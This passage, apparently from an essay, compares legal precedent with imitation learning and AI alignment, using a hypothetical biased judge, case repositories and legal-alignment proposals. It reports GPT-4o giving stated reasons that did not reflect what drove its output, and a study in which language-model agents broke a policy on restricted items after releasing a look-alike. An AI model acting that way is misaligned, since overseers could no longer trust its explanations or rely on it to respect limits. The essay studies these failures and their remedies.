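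Even the successful predictions may not come from self-knowledge. One of Meta's Llama models, trained on records of the smaller Qwen model's behaviour, predicted that model's reactions as well as the Qwen model itself did after the same training. If the Qwen model had private access to the causes of its answers, it should have done better. Another group compared the same two models and did find such an advantage, and nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

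### How far to trust a stated reason

In these experiments, whether a decider mentioned a factor was poor evidence of whether it had affected the decision. American judges cited precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions, and most of the Chinese judges left out precedent that apparently did affect theirs.

This doesn't show that any particular judge was insincere. Each judge decided the general's appeal only once, so the experiment can show what influenced the judges as a group but not what influenced any one of them. If the 35-point estimate is right, at least 35 in every 100 such judges would have ruled differently on the other defendant, but their written reasons don't show which ones. Some of the others may have described their reasoning accurately, and those who were influenced by the defendant's character may not have known it.

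Researchers can check a model's stated reason more directly because they can run the same case again with different facts. If a refund depended on whether hot water counts as an amenity, changing the recorded outcome of somebody else's claim should make no difference. A stated reason is therefore a useful hypothesis, but it is good evidence of what drove a decision only if changing the fact it names changes the decision and changing the facts it leaves out does not. GPT-4o's citations of precedent passed the first part of that test under the original instructions but failed it once the instructions mentioned sympathy.

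## Whether a binding reason is the same thing as a cause

The main objection to comparing precedent with imitation learning is that a binding reason need not be a cause. The ratio of a case is a claim about what ought to govern later cases, while a causal model of an expert is a claim about what produced the expert's actions. If a judge decides from a bad motive but gives a sound reason, later courts should follow the reason, but a machine that correctly identifies the cause will learn the motive. Similarly, GPT-4o's citations of precedent could be legally sound even if they misidentify what caused its output.

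The difference is hard to see in the brake-light example because both questions have the same answer. A pedestrian in the road made the driver brake and was also a good reason to brake.

### A judge who dislikes an accent

Suppose a judge hears 400 requests to appeal after the deadline, and the law allows a late appeal if illness kept the applicant from filing on time. Half the applicants had been ill, and half have a foreign accent. The accent sways the judge, perhaps unconsciously.

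| Applicants | Number | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, local accent | 100 | 100 |
| Ill, foreign accent | 100 | 30 |
| Not ill, local accent | 100 | 0 |
| Not ill, foreign accent | 100 | 0 |

When the judge allows a request, the stated reason is that illness prevented the applicant from filing on time. The judge refused 70 other ill applicants, stating that their illness was not serious enough, although they were just as ill as those who succeeded.

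If an engineer had actors present the same request in different accents, the judge's decision would often change, so the accent is a cause. A learner that relies on the accent is right about what drives the judge, so this is not causal confusion. The biased rule "allow the appeal if the applicant was ill and has a local accent" matches the judge's decision in 370 of 400 cases (92.5 percent), while the lawful rule "allow it if the applicant was ill" matches it in 330 (82.5 percent). De Haan and colleagues' search would keep the accent if this judge supplied the right answers used to score features.

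A later court would use the same decisions differently. In Horty's reason model, each successful request implies that illness outweighs the missed deadline, and each refusal of an equally ill applicant implies the opposite. The decisions are inconsistent unless accent is a factor, which the law doesn't allow, so some of them must be mistakes. The court can use the rule about illness to tell which. But it must already know that illness is a good reason and accent a bad one, because nothing in the table shows this.

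The judge is imaginary, but the defendant's character apparently influenced real judges in the general's appeal. Such influences are also a problem for a suggestion by Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, that a machine might learn the law by observing judges. Boeglin thinks watching judges may show what is legal, whereas watching people does not show what is ethical, because they often act unethically. The suggestion draws on a definition of law by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, which Boeglin calls controversial: "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". By that definition, the accent is part of the law in the imaginary judge's courtroom, at least until a higher court steps in.

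### Why courts follow decisions they think are wrong

Precedents have practical authority, so a lower court must usually follow a higher court's decision even if it is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people normally give their own past decisions only theoretical authority. They use those decisions as a shortcut to the right answer and reconsider if they have doubts.

Equal treatment is a familiar argument for making courts behave differently, but it is weak when the earlier decision was wrong. As the Encyclopedia puts it, "Equality does not demand the repetition of mistakes." The argument is stronger when the law leaves more than one acceptable answer. For example, if someone innocently buys stolen goods, some legal systems let the buyer keep them and others return them to the owner. Neither answer is clearly wrong, so once a court has chosen one, it would be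 unfair to give the next buyer the other.

People also rely on past decisions, but their reliance alone does not justify courts in following them. A company that buys stationery in January gives its supplier no right to expect another order in June. People are entitled to expect courts to follow precedent only if courts already do so or have some independent reason to.

Predictability, the usual justification, is a better reason to follow even mistaken decisions, but a predictable law can still be bad. The Encyclopedia suggests that lower courts should perhaps be free to depart from a higher court's decision when it is clearly morally undesirable, which is more freedom than many common-law systems give them.

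A machine learning to drive usually has no such reason to repeat a mistake. Suppose drivers choose the right action 95 percent of the time, and nine of them stop at an amber light while a tenth drives through. If the learner had no view beforehand, the odds that stopping is right are

$$\frac{0.95^9 \times 0.05}{0.05^9 \times 0.95} = 19^8,$$

or about 17 billion to one. The learner should ignore the tenth driver. In court, the count would not matter, because one Supreme Court ruling outweighs the contrary views of nine trial judges.

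The arithmetic assumes that drivers make their mistakes independently, but the biased judge made the same mistake 70 times. A learner that expected this judge to be right 95 percent of the time and to err only at random would see 70 refusals and 30 successes among the ill applicants with foreign accents, and would conclude that the 30 correct decisions were the errors.

### When a machine should defer

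A designer would want a learner to treat examples as evidence when the right action does not depend on who demonstrated it. A robot that plugs in cables should be able to learn from a clumsy operator without copying the clumsiness. Treating examples as practical authority makes more sense when a decision is right partly because of who made it, as when a family limits what its AI assistant may spend. It also makes sense when several answers are acceptable and people need the same one every time.

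A hospital robot might need both attitudes. It should improve on a surgeon's stitching if it can, but not revise the hospital's decision about who may consent for an unconscious patient. Someone also needs the power to overrule such decisions, because a machine that treats a mistake as binding may repeat it thousands of times before anyone complains.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested something close to this choice. They asked 35 members of three Reddit communities to judge whether moderators should keep or remove comments, and 60 other people to rate how toxic social media posts were. In one version, participants worked from written guidelines. In the other, they saw 15 similar past cases with their outcomes and marked the ones that applied as precedents. The outcomes of the marked cases then determined the decision.

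In four of the five groups tested, the decisions based on precedents matched the group's recorded judgments more often than those based on guidelines, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. When language models did the same tasks, the gains in those groups were 20.8 to 32.9 points. In the fifth group, r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask strangers to judge their behavior, neither gain was statistically significant.

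After reading the past cases, participants also made their own final decisions, which did not have to follow the precedents they had marked. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. On r/AmItheAsshole, they were 20 points more accurate. The results suggest that people often benefit from deferring to a community's past decisions when trying to apply its standards. But Chen and Zhang compared the binding and non-binding decisions only with guideline-based decisions, not with each other, so the evidence that binding itself helped is indirect.

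Accuracy in this test meant agreement with what moderators or raters had already decided. That is a reasonable measure of whether a decision fits a community's standards, but a faithful copy of the biased judge would also score well on it.

### Repositories of cases

The past cases Chen and Zhang used included outcomes but no reasons. Both also worked on *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broader proposal to build collections of cases that show an AI system how to respond to difficult requests.

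The team began with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asked for a legal strategy. In August 2023, 20 legal experts met in small groups to discuss which kinds of answer were appropriate, from a refusal to detailed advice, and what their choices depended on. For the game company, they mentioned whether children played the games and which states the company operated in.

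GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a question, varying one such fact. In one set, the company's advertisers collect no data, collect it for themselves, or collect it and share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public rate possible answers to each version. If the ratings differ between versions, the varied fact probably matters.

The experts' reasons determine which facts to vary, but a finished entry needs only the case and a judgment about which answers are appropriate. The 2023 paper gives examples of the process but does not test whether a repository improves a model's behavior. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) reported that nobody had yet used the approach to train a language model, though the team intended to. Caputo has since begun working with the team.

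Caputo argues that jurisprudence and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, both try to guide powerful decision-makers in unforeseen situations. The article's main criticism of the repositories resembles Stone's criticism of Goodhart. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out, and the repositories offer no way to identify the important ones except by asking experts. As a result, nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the cases to a new one, and supplying enough cases to remove the doubt would be impractical.

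Caputo would instead start with principles chosen by the public, such as fairness. A language model would generate examples of each principle, including borderline ones, and members of the public would decide whether each example fit the principle and explain why. The model could then learn from their decisions and explanations. The article proposes this method but does not test it.

Recording reasons also has a drawback. Cases are appealing partly because people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on why, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people may all think that a website should treat children differently from adults, some because children are easily harmed and others because parents should decide. A repository that records only outcomes preserves this agreement, but the model must infer how far it extends. Adding the reasons gives the model more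 guidance but brings the disagreement back.

### Learning from the law itself

Courts have already built a far larger collection of cases, most of which include reasons. Boeglin argues that law could act as a "coach" for AI systems as well as an umpire that penalizes them. Statutes and judgments supply general principles and worked applications. Studying which analogies courts have accepted or rejected might also help a machine handle distribution shift. Boeglin adds that in a democracy, law has a better claim to legitimacy than any rival set of rules for behavior.

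Boeglin claims that lawyers largely agree about the law, and cites as evidence that federal appeals courts uphold more than 90 percent of trial courts' decisions. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions. The case for the coach also rests on an argument rather than an experiment.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system to find out who owns some anonymous social media accounts, and the system's standing instructions include "respect privacy". They suggest that the system look at similar past cases and ask what the instruction was meant to achieve. Tests of whether AI systems use legal methods this way are still at an early stage. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested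 two methods modelled on how lawyers read and revise written rules. One prompted models with strategies for interpretation, and the other repeatedly rewrote ambiguous rules. Both showed "initial promise" in limiting ambiguity, but neither used precedent.

The law can be unjust, and it leaves a lot out. Most lies, for example, are legal. Kolt and colleagues accept both criticisms. They regard legal compliance as a minimum that other methods must build on, and acknowledge that breaking the law is sometimes right, as in some acts of civil disobedience.

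Other critics object that a very capable system will probably understand what the law requires, and the danger is that it won't act accordingly. Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could already list the traits they were supposed to have without reliably showing them. Defenders reply that somebody must still choose the values to teach the system, and that democratic law is the best available source, but this doesn't address whether the system will act on those values.

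Kolt and colleagues also propose requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications for their decisions, as officials often must. In American administrative law, whether a decision is lawful can depend on the reasons the agency gave for it. The example of the biased judge shows how this requirement could fail, because "the illness was not serious enough" is a valid kind of reason but was false here.

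An insincere reason can still be useful. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, stress that the parties and the public must be able to scrutinize every step of a legal decision. An applicant with a foreign accent could show that the judge had accepted equally serious illnesses from other people, and an appeal court could hold the judge to that standard. The judge's reason would then constrain later decisions even though it had not caused the earlier ones.

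### Rules that survive a change

The best reply to the objection is that a court and a learner both need a rule that still works when circumstances change. "Brake when the light is on" fails once the learner is driving, and a version of *Donoghue* limited to snails fails when the next bottle contains a mouse. Contrasting cases help identify a better rule in both fields, as do records of why someone made a decision.

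*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (November 2026) shows why this matters even when the earlier decision is right. The researchers gave language-model agents queues of items, some of which a policy restricted. An agent was more likely to break the policy on a restricted item if it had already correctly released one that looked similar. A single look-alike raised violations in every model tested, and adding three more had little further effect. When the researchers changed the recorded decision on the look-alike to "skip" or "ask", the agents' decisions on the restricted item shifted toward the new decision.

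A lawyer would say that the agents followed a precedent they should have distinguished. Writing each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87 percent of the effect, and it worked better than repeating the rule in the models where the researchers compared the two. In legal terms, the status was the material fact, and the agents did better when it was stated alongside the item. The researchers also propose training on contrasting cases that pair each restricted item with a look-alike the policy allows the agent to release.

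This is a good reason for engineers to study legal methods, but it does not remove the objection. The rule "Allow the appeal if the applicant was ill and has a local accent" can also hold when circumstances change. It would still predict the same judge's decisions next year, in another town, and for other illnesses. Contrasting cases would confirm the rule because it correctly describes what the judge does.

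Contrasting cases and recorded reasons are more useful together, because here the cases show that the accent affected the decisions, while the judge gave only illness as a reason. A designer who wants to predict the judge's decisions should include the accent in the model, but one who is building a system to decide appeals should leave it out and have someone reconsider the 70 refusals.
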